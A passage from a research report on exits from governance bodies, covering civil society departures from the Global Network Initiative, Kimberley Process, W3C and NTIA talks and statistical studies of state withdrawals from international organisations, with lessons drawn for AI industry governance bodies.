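| 2024 | $1,312,303 |

Revenue rose in 2016, when the telecom companies were observers, but fell in 2017, when they became full members. Revenue that year was only 9% higher than in 2015, even though the Initiative had grown from five companies to twelve. The timing of payments may explain part of this, but for the first few years the centre's doubts looked justified.

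Revenue passed $1 million in 2019 and has stayed above that level, so the Initiative eventually got the larger budget the centre wanted. The filings list nearly all the money as "contributions" and do not separate company fees from grants, so they can't show whether the telecom companies accounted for the increase. Nothing links the increase to a resignation three years earlier. The Initiative also spent more than it received in both 2023 and 2024, and it has far more members than it did in 2016.

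The NYU centre left on good terms, saying it still believed in the Initiative's mission and would engage again when the Initiative was ready to tackle "these fundamental questions". It did not say what would count as tackling them. A budget above $1 million might have met part of the condition, but the good-faith standard presumably would not have. The Initiative does not seem to have replied publicly.

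### Human Rights in China

Human Rights in China gave the least explanation of the three. It was a founding member and had served on the board, but its July 2016 statement, *HRIC Resigns Global Network Initiative Membership*, does not describe any earlier attempt at reform or make a demand. The statement called "meaningful compliance" and "rigorous implementation" more critical than ever, which implies that the group found them lacking. The group said it would put its resources into other ways of dealing with the problems China posed.

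One of those problems was self-censorship, when a company removes or avoids content before any official asks. This is hard to catch in the Initiative's assessments, which concentrate on how companies respond to government demands, because there may be no demand to examine. An assessor could in principle investigate self-censorship in China through a case study of how a company operates there, but outsiders would probably never know, because the Initiative identifies so few cases.

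The Initiative has since shown little public sign of doing more about China. *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) gave examples of places covered by the Initiative's policy statements, including Russia, Pakistan and Taiwan but not mainland China. None of the companies on the Initiative's assessment lists is Chinese. But the examples were not a complete list, and some of the most useful work may be confidential, so this doesn't prove neglect.

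Human Rights in China praised the Initiative's policy work and did not criticise those who stayed. It said it was leaving "at this time" and welcomed future work with others on "diverse platforms", but it set no condition for rejoining. From this statement, an outsider can't easily tell whether it was objecting to weak enforcement or, as a small organisation, choosing to spend its time elsewhere.

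Human Rights in China left less than six months after the NYU centre, and both were concerned about compliance, so the two departures could be the start of an exit cascade. But Human Rights in China did not mention NYU or the telecom companies, and it could have reached the same decision alone if it disliked the 2015 change of standard.

### Who joined and who came back

The Global Network Initiative survived the three resignations and grew. MSI Integrity's *Global Network Initiative* counted 38 members at the end of 2016: five companies, nine investors, thirteen academic members and eleven civil society groups. By the end of 2025 there were 125, including 19 that had joined that year. The Initiative also found new members with expertise similar to that of the members it had lost. The Initiative's *GNI Welcomes the Open Technology Institute at New America* (2017) announced the arrival of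 a group that combines technical research with policy advocacy, much as EFF does.

Companies had also been leaving, more quietly. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Presents 2013 Annual Report* (2014) disclosed that Evoca and Websense had left because of "independent business decisions", a phrase too broad to explain their departures. Evoca's founder promised to keep following the principles. Procera, also listed as a member in EFF's letter, was no longer among the five company members by March 2017.

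EFF, the NYU centre and Human Rights in China do not appear to have rejoined. MacKinnon, however, returned in August 2026 as an individual academic member, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2026). She had been on the founding board, insisted on tough evaluation in 2008, and later started Ranking Digital Rights, which evaluates companies from outside. She does not appear to have left the Initiative in protest, so her return doesn't mean that anyone has answered the complaints of those who did. It is still mildly encouraging that someone with her record on evaluation thought the Initiative worth rejoining.

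MacKinnon said her interest was renewed partly because AI had taken the threats to privacy and free expression to "a whole new level". Since 2024 the Initiative has guided assessors to examine how companies check the risks of their AI features, and Zoom's first assessment covered its use of privacy reviews for such features. The Global Network Initiative's *News & Media Releases* recorded another arrival in November 2026, when AppLogic Networks became a full member after a year as an observer. It must now undergo assessment.

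## Departures after a lost argument: conflict diamonds, web standards and facial recognition

Many of the complaints about the Global Network Initiative were hard to check because outsiders saw little of what happened inside it. Some civil society groups have left other bodies after losing on one narrow issue, such as the wording of a definition or a company's duty to ask for consent. These groups put their demands in writing before they left, so anyone can check whether the demands were later met.

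### What counts as a conflict diamond

The Kimberley Process, launched in 2003, is an international scheme in which governments certify that rough diamonds have not financed rebels. Participating countries pass laws to control diamond imports and exports and may trade rough diamonds only with each other. The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). Governments make the decisions, while the industry's World Diamond Council and a Civil Society Coalition of campaign groups attend as observers.

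The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance armed conflict against legitimate governments. The definition covers stones that a militia sells to buy weapons after seizing a mine, but not stones from the same mine if the national army seizes it and shoots the miners. Participants have claimed to stop 99.8% of the trade in conflict diamonds, but Joanne Lebert, who runs the Canadian non-profit IMPACT, said in Devex's *Can the EU revive a troubled scheme against conflict diamonds?* that the definition was "so narrow as to be obsolete". Almost any body can report a high success rate by defining the problem narrowly enough, and an AI body could do the same if it let developers decide what counts as a serious incident.

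Changing the definition requires consensus, so every participant has a veto. Franziska Bieri, an academic who wrote a book on the scheme, told Devex that some country is always willing to use its veto for an ally. Even if a resignation shames most governments into supporting a change, a single government can still block it.

If each of the 60 participants independently had a 95% chance of accepting a reform, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. If a resignation raised each participant's chance to 97%, the chance that all would accept would still be only about 16%. Real governments vote in blocs, so agreement is more likely than this if every bloc is open to persuasion, but impossible if even one is not.

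### One founder leaves and another stays

The Zimbabwean army seized the Marange diamond fields in 2008 and killed around 200 miners. The Kimberley Process banned trade in Marange diamonds in 2009, then approved exports in November 2011. Campbell reports in *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process* that the United States abstained, although it had its own sanctions against Zimbabwe.

Global Witness, which first exposed the blood diamond trade in 1998 and helped found the scheme, left that December. It said in its statement that the scheme had also failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and years of rule-breaking by Venezuela. It wanted diamond companies to use independent audits and regular public disclosure to prove that their stones were clean, and it wanted governments to require this by law.

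The World Diamond Council asked Global Witness to reconsider, arguing that nobody can contribute to a process they have left. It also pointed out, fairly, that the scheme had held up legal exports from Marange for two years. Neither the Partnership on AI nor the Frontier Model Forum has a sanction nearly as strong as a two-year export ban.

The other founding campaign group, Partnership Africa Canada, stayed, but its research director, Alan Martin, told JCK, "Every reason they gave for leaving we agree with." He warned that if the scheme was still stalling at the end of 2012, after a year with the United States as chair, other human-rights groups would start discussing whether to leave too.

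The deadline passed without a new definition, and Partnership Africa Canada stayed for another five years. By then governments had little reason to take such warnings seriously. In 2016 the campaign groups boycotted the scheme for the year without leaving it, because the chair was the United Arab Emirates, whose trading controls they considered lax. Australia then took the chair for a year of reform.

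That failed too. On 14 December 2017, Partnership Africa Canada, by then renamed IMPACT, announced its departure at the plenary, the scheme's annual meeting. IMPACT's *Non-profit announces departure from conflict diamonds certification scheme* (2017) lists the unchanged definition among its reasons, along with weak controls inside countries. Its own research had found diamonds from the Central African Republic entering the legal trade through Cameroon despite an embargo. In its speech to the plenary, IMPACT (2017) said that governments had always "welcomed, debated" its calls for change but then made no meaningful changes. It also complained of personal attacks on campaigners. Otherwise, its case was much like the one Global Witness had made six years earlier.

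### What staying achieved

Ten civil society groups remained after IMPACT left, one from Belgium and nine from African countries. Lebert thought IMPACT's departure "could open the floodgates", and the Belgian group said it was considering its position. No series of departures followed, and the Coalition attended the 2025 plenary in Dubai, hosted by the government whose chairmanship it had boycotted nine years earlier.

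The groups that stayed have not won a new definition either. Attempts failed in 2019 and 2022, the second after the World Diamond Council's president had warned that failure was "not an option". In May 2025 an association of African diamond producers proposed wording that seemed to have broad support, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. But the Dubai plenary that November ended in deadlock after five days. IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) reported that Canada, the European Union and other Western participants wanted the definition to cover armed forces acting for a state. Many African producers thought this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty.

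The campaign groups came closest to agreement in Dubai. In *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), its closing remarks there, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition was relieved that its phrase "systematic or widespread violence" seemed near consensus after more than eight years of pushing. It blamed no single group for the failure to agree and said that "vetoes came from all sides".

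A year later, the World Diamond Council's new president told delegates in New Delhi that they needed to decide on only two words. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the plenary ended in early December 2026 without a decision. The scheme therefore still has essentially the definition it started with in 2003.

Neither staying nor leaving achieved anything on the main issue. The groups that stayed did a little better on smaller matters. Soon after Global Witness left, those groups issued a list of demands, which JCK published. They wanted the scheme's charter to include human rights, and they called for more independent monitoring, publication of all monitoring reports and some form of administrative support.

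The scheme now has a secretariat, and the 2026 plenary agreed how to fund it until 2029. This meets the campaigners' last demand, but they can't take all the credit because the World Diamond Council had also wanted a secretariat. Lebert had doubted that a secretariat would help much while every government kept its veto. Monitoring remains poor. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained in 2025 that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit, that others filed no annual reports, and that some participants were trying to reduce the coalition's role in oversight.

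Staying also allowed the Coalition to witness the Dubai talks. Without it, outsiders would have had to rely on accounts from the industry and from governments, some of which were blaming each other. This is probably the best argument for remaining in a body that refuses to reform, and it applies to AI bodies that meet in private.

The groups that left saved time, which Global Witness told Devex in 2018 was its main reason for leaving. Global Witness and IMPACT turned to an approach based on guidance from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under this approach, companies have to check their own supply chains instead of relying on a government certificate. The two groups hoped the European Union would promote this for diamonds, but its conflict minerals law leaves diamonds out. If neither approach changes the rules, leaving is the better choice for an international group with other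 campaigns to run. It may be worse for a small group in Sierra Leone or Guinea, which may have no other regular chance to challenge its own government in front of foreign buyers.

The two founders are hard to compare because they were trying to change the same scheme. Global Witness's exit may have added urgency to Partnership Africa Canada's demands, or weakened the Coalition by removing its most experienced member. Bieri thought the loss of both founders badly damaged the scheme's claim to represent civil society along with states and industry. The scheme still issued certificates, and governments had a strong reason to stay whatever campaigners thought, because a country that left would lose its legal trade in rough diamonds with all the other participants. Companies that leave an AI body face no comparable loss, so a body that lost its credibility might lose members more quickly.

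### EFF and copy protection on the web

EFF left the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) almost three months before IMPACT's last plenary opened. The W3C has more than 400 member organisations and writes the technical standards that browsers and websites follow. In 2013 it took on Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard that lets browsers play copy-protected video, such as Netflix films, without a separate plug-in. EFF formally objected. That same year, EFF also resigned from the Global Network Initiative over secret surveillance orders.

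EFF worried mainly about laws such as section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbid people to bypass copy protection, even for an otherwise lawful purpose. Researchers who bypass it to look for a security flaw can be sued even if they haven't copied any films.

As a compromise, EFF offered to drop its opposition to the standard if W3C made members promise not to use these laws in connection with EME unless they also had some other legal claim. A studio could still sue a pirate for copyright infringement, but it could not sue someone merely for getting past the lock to test a browser's security or to add warnings about flashing images for viewers with epilepsy.

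According to EFF, W3C's leaders instead offered a non-binding discussion group, which would have reported long after the standard was finished. In July 2017 W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, overruled the objections. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) explains that W3C had tried and failed several times to find consensus on such a promise, and that a minority's request should not block the standard.

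The decision did include some concessions. W3C recommended that companies not use these laws against security and privacy researchers, and the standard's editors gathered its scattered privacy requirements into one place. But a recommendation would do little to protect a researcher in court. These small gains came from arguing inside W3C, before EFF resigned.

EFF then filed what it called the first appeal against a director's decision in W3C's history. EFF (2017) asked for a vote on whether members should negotiate the promise before W3C published the standard. The vote that W3C (2017) reported was instead on whether to support the director's decision to publish, with 108 in favour, 57 against and 20 abstentions.

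Of the members that took part, 58% supported publication, or 65% if abstentions are excluded. Fewer than half of W3C's members took part. Members that wanted both the standard and the promise had to choose between them, so the vote settled whether W3C would publish but left it unclear how many members supported EFF's compromise.

W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day. By then the major browsers and video companies were already using EME, and, according to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*, official approval would change little commercially. This largely explains why EFF lost. The companies could have kept using EME without W3C's approval, whereas W3C risked becoming irrelevant to online video if it refused. In the terms of Clark and colleagues' model, W3C depended more on the companies than on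 EFF. An AI standards body would be in the same position if it began writing rules for a practice that every large developer had already adopted.

EFF said it would keep suing the US government to overturn the law, lobby legislatures abroad and defend people who exposed flaws in EME. It had been fighting the law outside W3C all along, so it gave up relatively little by leaving.

### The facial recognition walkout

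In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, announced talks between companies and privacy groups on commercial facial recognition. The goal, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". A company could refuse to adopt the code, but it would take a legal risk if it adopted the code publicly and then broke it, because US regulators can punish companies for deceiving customers about their privacy practices.

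The talks began in February 2014, and nine participants withdrew together on 16 June 2015. They were eight organisations, including EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Consumer Federation of America, and the privacy scholar Alvaro Bedoya, who signed as an individual. EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015) described them as all the privacy advocates who had taken part in the full process.

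The groups left over a dispute about consent. They believed that in many situations a company should get people's consent before identifying them by their faces. The industry participants could not agree on any concrete situation in which this should apply, not even when a company tracked strangers along a public street and identified them by name.

The groups' request was not radical. Illinois and Texas already required consent by law. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2015 report by Congress's audit office, found that most suggested best practices called for consent before using the technology to identify someone from anonymous images. Access Now later wanted the Partnership on AI to go much further and support bans.

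Bedoya argued in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that most leading companies already turned facial recognition on only for customers who opted in, and that their trade associations had taken a weaker position than the companies had. This is plausible, since an association also has to satisfy its least careful members. It is also a reason to be wary of an AI company that behaves well on its own but leaves its trade association to negotiate the rules.

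NTIA continued with the remaining participants, who met three more times and agreed on a document on 15 June 2016. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* does not recommend that companies obtain consent. It uses the word "encouraged" nine times, and the factors it encourages companies to consider include whether enrolment is "voluntary or involuntary". It excludes security uses, such as spotting shoplifters. One footnote refers to "personal wellness data", which is unrelated to faces and appears to be left over from another set of guidelines.

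The privacy groups' walkout was partly why NTIA failed to get the binding agreement it wanted, according to a second report from the audit office, GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). The planned enforceable code became a list of suggestions, which looks like hollowing out. Staying would probably have produced a weak code or none, though, because the industry had refused to accept a consent requirement while the groups were still taking part. By leaving, the groups at least avoided endorsing a weak one. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) called the result unworthy of the term "best practices".

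No company appears to have publicly adopted the document. Several trade associations praised it, and the biometrics industry's own association endorsed it, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Facial recognition guidelines issued by NTIA and approved by IBIA* (2016) reported, but an association's endorsement does not bind its members. Few participants had adopted an earlier NTIA group's 2013 code for mobile apps either, according to Inside Privacy's *NTIA multistakeholder group reaches consensus on best practices for commercial use*. So many of the recommendations only encourage companies to consider things that an outsider would struggle to tell which companies had followed them.

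The Consumer Federation of America concluded that the country needed laws instead. Washington State passed one on consent for biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, in 2017. Illinois's 2008 law had more force because it lets individuals sue, and in January 2020 Facebook announced a proposed $550 million settlement of claims under it. Industry representatives told GAO that state laws like this one had kept companies from testing or offering the technology in those states. The walkout did not cause the Illinois law, which came first, but the groups had good reason to work for legislation rather than a code that companies could ignore.

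### Comparing the outcomes

These cases show what the departing groups could withhold, but not how often exit threats work, because a successful threat seldom ends in a resignation. The Kimberley Process could certify diamonds without Global Witness, and W3C could publish its standard without EFF. NTIA, however, sought an agreement among all the participants, which became impossible once every privacy group had left. A campaign group in an AI body probably has most influence when the body has publicly promised a result that needs the group's agreement, and when the other campaign groups are willing to leave with it.

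| | Kimberley Process | World Wide Web Consortium | NTIA facial recognition talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Whether conflict diamonds include those linked to violence by governments | Whether members must promise not to sue people merely for bypassing copy protection | Whether companies need consent to identify people by their faces |
| Who left | Global Witness (2011), IMPACT (2017) | EFF (2017) | Eight organisations and one individual (2015) |
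| Effort before leaving | Almost 9 years for Global Witness, almost 15 for IMPACT | About 4 years, including a formal objection, a compromise and an appeal | 16 months of meetings and drafting |
| Concession won | None on the definition by December 2026; a secretariat, which the industry also wanted | Non-binding advice not to sue researchers, given before EFF left | None on consent |
| Fate of the body | Still certifies diamonds, with repeated deadlocks over reform | Published the standard and continued | Produced non-binding recommendations in 2016, then ended |
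| Where the leavers took the fight | Supply-chain checks by companies, and laws to require them | Courts and legislatures | Privacy legislation |

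## Statistics on governments that leave international bodies

Measuring how often members leave, or how often a threat to leave works, requires counting the exits that attracted no attention as well as the famous ones. Nobody seems to have done this for AI bodies, but the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have done it for governments. Their book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) covers 198 states and 534 organisations over more than a century. They also ran the survey experiments on how American voters judge a withdrawal.

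### How the researchers counted exits

International organisations announce membership changes in different ways, and no common register records them. For *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) therefore searched news reports and filled gaps from archives and other sources. They found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals by the state and 101 were suspensions by the remaining members. Almost 70% of the suspensions followed coups, seriously flawed elections or similar political decline, according to their summary for Good Authority.

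The 387 withdrawals average between three and four a year worldwide. Most countries (127) have withdrawn from at least one organisation, but only 90 of the 534 organisations have lost a member this way. Withdrawals showed no upward trend up to 2022, even though the number of organisations kept growing.

A search of news reports is more likely to miss a small state leaving a commodity council in the 1930s than the United States leaving UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Still, the dataset is probably much more complete than any list of departures from AI bodies could be. A state usually has to give formal notice, which leaves a record, whereas a company can let its membership of an AI body lapse without telling anyone.

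It covers only formal organisations, defined as those with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. This definition excludes the G7 and the Paris Agreement. It would also exclude the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the Global Network Initiative, even if all their members were governments.

The rate at which governments leave international organisations clearly doesn't apply to voluntary AI governance bodies. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) counted each year of each organisation's life separately and found that at least one member announced a withdrawal in 1.4% of those years. At that rate, an organisation would have about a 13% chance of at least one such announcement in ten years. By contrast, the Partnership on AI lost seven of its 23 listed companies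 in about one year.

### Threats that states don't carry out

States threaten to leave international bodies much more often than they leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that, "by some calculations", about 90% of threats never lead to withdrawal. In an interview with Khan (2025), *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*, Vabulas put the figure at 80%. The difference may come partly from what counts as a threat. In the interview, she classed the announced departure of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger from the International Criminal Court as only a threat so far, because it could not take effect for a year.

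Either way, when news reports say that a government may leave an organisation, it will probably stay. But this does not mean that 80% or 90% of threats succeed. Vabulas told Khan that states back down because they change their minds, change governments, or make some progress in the talks. The threat has worked only in the last case. Kenya threatened to leave the court and is still a member, but it remains hostile.

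The figure is also a poor guide for a body deciding whether to give way. Suppose members make 100 threats and carry out ten. If the body concedes in 50 cases and all ten exits follow refusals, members leave after 20% of refusals, double the headline rate. If it concedes in 80 cases, they leave after 50% of refusals. An AI body that treated every threat as 90% bluff could therefore seriously underestimate the risk of refusing.

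Some threats to leave do work. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It won lower costs, particularly compared with China, and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. The same year Donald Trump threatened to leave NATO, and the other members moved faster to meet their 2014 agreement to spend 2% of national income on defence.

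The threat to leave NATO looks like discipline, since it pushed members to keep a promise they had already made, though Russia's seizure of Crimea had given them another good reason to keep it. The threat to leave the postal union changed the rules in favour of the country that made it. A large AI company could threaten to leave a governance body for either purpose, and the success rate of threats, even if it were known, would not distinguish the two.

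In their 2023 article *When Do Withdrawal Threats Achieve Reform in Intergovernmental Organizations?*, Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined the conditions under which such threats succeed. In later work that draws on the article, they call these conditions "quite nuanced" and warn that a state that threatens too often stops being believed. In their 2024 study, they add that even important states do not always get what they want, and that what a state would lose by leaving limits whether it can make a credible threat.

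Successful threats are hard to learn from because states presumably make threats when they expect to win. Take a hypothetical group of 100 dissatisfied governments, of which 20 are hard to replace and would win 60% of the time, while the other 80 would win 5% of the time. If all 20 of the strong governments make threats but only ten of the weak ones do, about 42% of threats succeed. If all 100 made threats, only 16% would succeed. A campaign group that copied a superpower's tactics could therefore do much worse than the success rate of past threats suggests.

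Selection can also work in the other direction. Duck of Minerva's *Decoding “America First”* argues that when a dissatisfied state has influence over an institution, public criticism is usually enough, because the institution and its other members make concessions. The strongest members would then seldom need to threaten to leave, and a count of threats would miss some of the most effective pressure. This fits the theoretical prediction that exit rights can matter even when no one uses them.

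### Which states leave

States are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members. The researchers measure this mainly by how countries vote at the United Nations. Such a state dislikes the organisation's policies and has few allies to help change them, so arguing for change from within is unlikely to work. Access Now was in much the same position at the Partnership on AI when it wanted bans that most other partners did not.

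States that are losing power relative to others are also more likely to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that this is because a declining country's bargaining position is better now than it will be later, while a rising country can wait. An AI developer that expected to fall behind its competitors might reason the same way, though it may also want to save the membership fee.

Populist or nationalist governments complain more about international organisations than other governments do, but have not left them at a higher rate. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that organisations with more authority or tougher enforcement did not lose more members. If the same held for AI governance bodies, they could add audits and penalties without losing more member companies.

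Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge that other studies have had mixed results. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found in 2021 that organisations with more authority suffered more withdrawals, while Dijkstra and Ghassim found no relationship in 2024. Even a finding that authority does not increase withdrawals would be of limited use to a body that wants to become stricter. States that dislike strong enforcement can stay out of a strict organisation from the start, so its members are mostly those that can live with the rules. Companies that joined an AI body with no audits have not shown that they would accept audits.

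About two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change, according to Good Authority. Some of the rest look more like attempts to escape accountability. Burundi completed its departure from the International Criminal Court in 2017, after the court began investigating abuses there. The Philippines left in 2019 after the court began looking into President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs", although leaving did not ultimately protect him. To distinguish these cases from sincere demands for reform, an outsider has to look at what was happening just before the state left. The same is true when a company leaves an AI governance body with an assessment coming up.

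### How many come back

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that about half of the states that withdraw from an organisation later rejoin it. Their 2024 study gives a figure of 40%. Both are probably minimums, because states that left recently have had little time to return.

Between 1919 and 2011 the United States withdrew from 12 organisations and rejoined six. The quickest return, to the International Labour Organization, came five years after the United States announced its withdrawal. The slowest, to a council that coordinates marine research, took 52 years. The median was 14 years, which is longer than the Partnership on AI has existed, and a company that rejoined an AI body after that long would return to a very different industry.

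A return also doesn't prove that the organisation fixed what the leaver had complained about. The United States announced in 1983 that it was leaving UNESCO and went back in 2003, citing UNESCO's budget cuts and better hiring, but it also wanted international support for the Iraq war. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly because it thought UNESCO's management had improved and partly because it didn't want China setting global standards in its absence. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

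States return partly because elections replace the governments that took them out. Companies also change chief executives, but new ones seldom promise to rejoin an ethics body. None of the seven companies that dropped off the Partnership's list in 2020 and early 2021 was back on it by March 2026, so companies may rejoin AI bodies much less often than states rejoin international ones.

### What leaving costs a state

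*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) tests whether leaving an international organisation damages a state's reputation and economy. After a withdrawal, analysts rated the country a greater political risk and investors had less confidence in it. It was less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states were less likely to sign treaties with it. Material losses, which the researchers looked for among economic organisations, were small on average. These organisations make up more than half of the total and are easier to compare.

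The small material losses are also partly due to selection. States that would lose a great deal by leaving mostly stay, so those that leave tend to have less to lose. A member forced out at random would presumably lose more on average. Some leavers also use other agreements to replace what they lost.

It is harder to tell whether leaving causes the reputational damage. A government that is turning away from its allies may leave an organisation and frighten investors in the same year, when it would have frightened them even if it had stayed. Likewise, a country might sign fewer treaties after an exit because it wants fewer.

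Leaving an AI body can damage a company's reputation only if somebody notices. Political risk analysts are paid to follow what governments do, and other states vote on Security Council seats, so they can directly punish a government that leaves an international body. Baidu's departure from the Partnership on AI attracted some suspicion in the press, but PayPal's and Salesforce's went almost unnoticed. An AI body that wanted members to fear for their reputations could start by publishing a list of everyone who leaves.

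### Whether others follow

Most withdrawals involve one country with a complaint about one organisation. Clusters of exits often come from a single country leaving several bodies at once. Canada, for example, left the UN's tourism organisation, a tropical timber organisation and the International Exhibitions Bureau after an austerity budget in the early 2010s.

The main exception is the departure of a powerful state, which makes further exits more likely. Britain left the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, and eight more countries followed by the end of 2017: Lithuania (2012), New Zealand (2013), Belgium, Denmark, France, Greece, Portugal and Slovakia. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe this as "a virtual domino effect", but they note that states may also leave at around the same time because they share a complaint. Seven of the eight were members of the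 European Union, and several had severe budget problems in those years. Some would probably have left even if Britain had stayed.

UNIDO had already lost a more important member without a run of exits. The United States announced in 1995 that it was leaving, which cost the organisation a quarter of its budget. UNIDO cut staff and restructured. Britain and Germany then decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. UNIDO's head tried but failed to bring the United States back. Britain and Denmark had both left less than twenty years later, though the reforms may have delayed their exits.

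The International Whaling Commission is a clearer case of shared complaints. Several whaling countries threatened to leave in 1959 over quotas, and others left after the commission agreed in 1982 to ban commercial whaling. The countries were reacting to the same decisions, so the first departure need not have caused the others. If several developers left an AI body just after it adopted a burdensome rule, the rule would probably be the reason.

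A painful exit can discourage other members from leaving. After Britain's long and difficult departure from the European Union, public support for integration rose in other member countries. An AI company's exit is unlikely to have this effect, since it could be over in a day and do the company almost no harm.

### Whether the organisation survives

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also tested whether withdrawals cause international organisations to end. They studied 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 ended. They counted an organisation as having ended if it fell below three members, closed its secretariat or went ten years without a full meeting, but not if it merged into a successor.

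Only 7% of the organisations that died had ever lost a member through withdrawal, so most deaths must have had other causes. The researchers also used a survival model to estimate how a withdrawal changed an organisation's risk of death in the following year, controlling for its size, region, purpose and other features. The table gives their main estimates as multiples of the normal risk.

| Announced withdrawal | Estimated risk of death in the next year | 95% range |
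|---|---|---|
| By any member | 1.6 times normal | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| By each additional member in the same year | 1.3 times normal | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| By a founding member | 5.3 times normal | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| By an economically powerful member | Close to zero | – |

The first two results are not statistically significant, and the researchers treat this as support for their view that ordinary withdrawals do not endanger an organisation. But the ranges are so wide that the data can't rule out that a withdrawal raises the risk sixfold or cuts it by more than half. It is safer to conclude that organisations usually survive withdrawals, mainly because few organisations shut down in any given year.

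The founding-member result is statistically significant but fragile. About 0.7% of organisations died in an average year, so a fivefold increase would still leave the risk below 4%. Founders withdrew only 74 times, which at that rate implies that the finding depends on two or three deaths. The result also stops being significant when withdrawals are dated from when they took effect instead of when they were announced.

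A founder may also leave because the organisation is already failing. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982 by not signing its new treaty. The council then failed to stop a collapse in tin prices, which new technology and oversupply had made almost inevitable, and it ceased to exist in 1990. Persuading the two countries to stay would not have been enough to save it.

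The result for powerful members is the strangest because, taken literally, it means that an organisation has almost no risk of dying after a rich country leaves. A survival model typically produces such an estimate when no deaths occur in the group. The study counted 100 withdrawals by powerful states, and at the ordinary death rate there would be a roughly even chance of seeing no deaths in the year after any of them. The estimate is therefore very weak evidence that losing a powerful member helps an organisation survive.

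Powerful states withdrew from 51 international organisations, and only five of those eventually ceased to exist. One was the International Bauxite Association, whose members mined the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, which produced 30% of the world's bauxite, announced its departure in 1991, and the members dissolved the association a few years later. An AI body whose purpose depended on including nearly all frontier developers would face a similar risk if the largest one left.

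The researchers also found that organisations were less likely to cease to exist when a state that had left later rejoined. This finding is partly circular, because a state can't rejoin an organisation that no longer exists.

Survival is a low bar, since an organisation with a secretariat and one full meeting every ten years counts as surviving even if its members ignore everything it decides. The study therefore can't detect hollowing out, which leaves a body in this condition. The Kimberley Process lost both of its founding campaign groups and still issues certificates. The Global Network Initiative lost two founding members, EFF and Human Rights in China, and then more than tripled its membership. Both would count as survivors, though they are in very different condition.

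The statistics are even less informative about very small bodies. The researchers excluded two organisations because they had so few members that the withdrawals amounted to dissolution. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so it could lose half of them and still pass the three-member test, but it would be a very different body.

### Whether exits lead to reform

There is less evidence on whether exits make bodies better or worse. In an interview for Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas said they wished they had been able to study how organisations adapt when states leave. In general, they think exit alone rarely brings about deep changes.

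Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) examined the question more directly by studying regional organisations, such as the European Union and the South American trade bloc Mercosur. They counted more than 120 threats to withdraw and more than 50 exits since 1945, then did case studies of how the organisations responded.

They found that greater pressure from a threatened or actual exit made institutional change more likely. But whether change happened, and in which direction, also depended on outside opportunities and on how power and preferences were divided among the members. When organisations changed, they often became stronger.

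This is probably the most encouraging evidence for the idea that exits discipline a body. But it is exploratory and based on patterns in selected cases, so it can't show what share of all 120 threats led to stronger institutions. A stronger regional organisation also doesn't necessarily have better rules, since members can strengthen its powers while serving the interests of whoever threatened to leave.

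The researchers who compiled the larger dataset suggest that an exit might help the remaining members agree, because the state that leaves tends to be the one that disagreed most. Their example is the recent pandemic treaty, a binding agreement that members of the World Health Organization might not have reached if the United States had taken part in the negotiations. But the treaty covers fewer countries as a result, and the health organisation has less money and expertise.

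This trade-off is harsher for AI bodies. A pandemic treaty without the United States still gives people elsewhere some protection, but a promise by five developers to delay dangerous models does much less good if a sixth developer releases one.

Most international organisations require a state to wait six months to a year after announcing its withdrawal before it can leave, and states usually keep paying their dues in the meantime. This gives the other members time to negotiate. The postal dispute ended during such a period, and so did the first US attempt to leave the World Health Organization, which a new president cancelled. An AI body could adopt a similar notice period. Without one, a company that announces its departure after a bad meeting may have no such chance to change its mind quietly.

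### The US withdrawals of 2026

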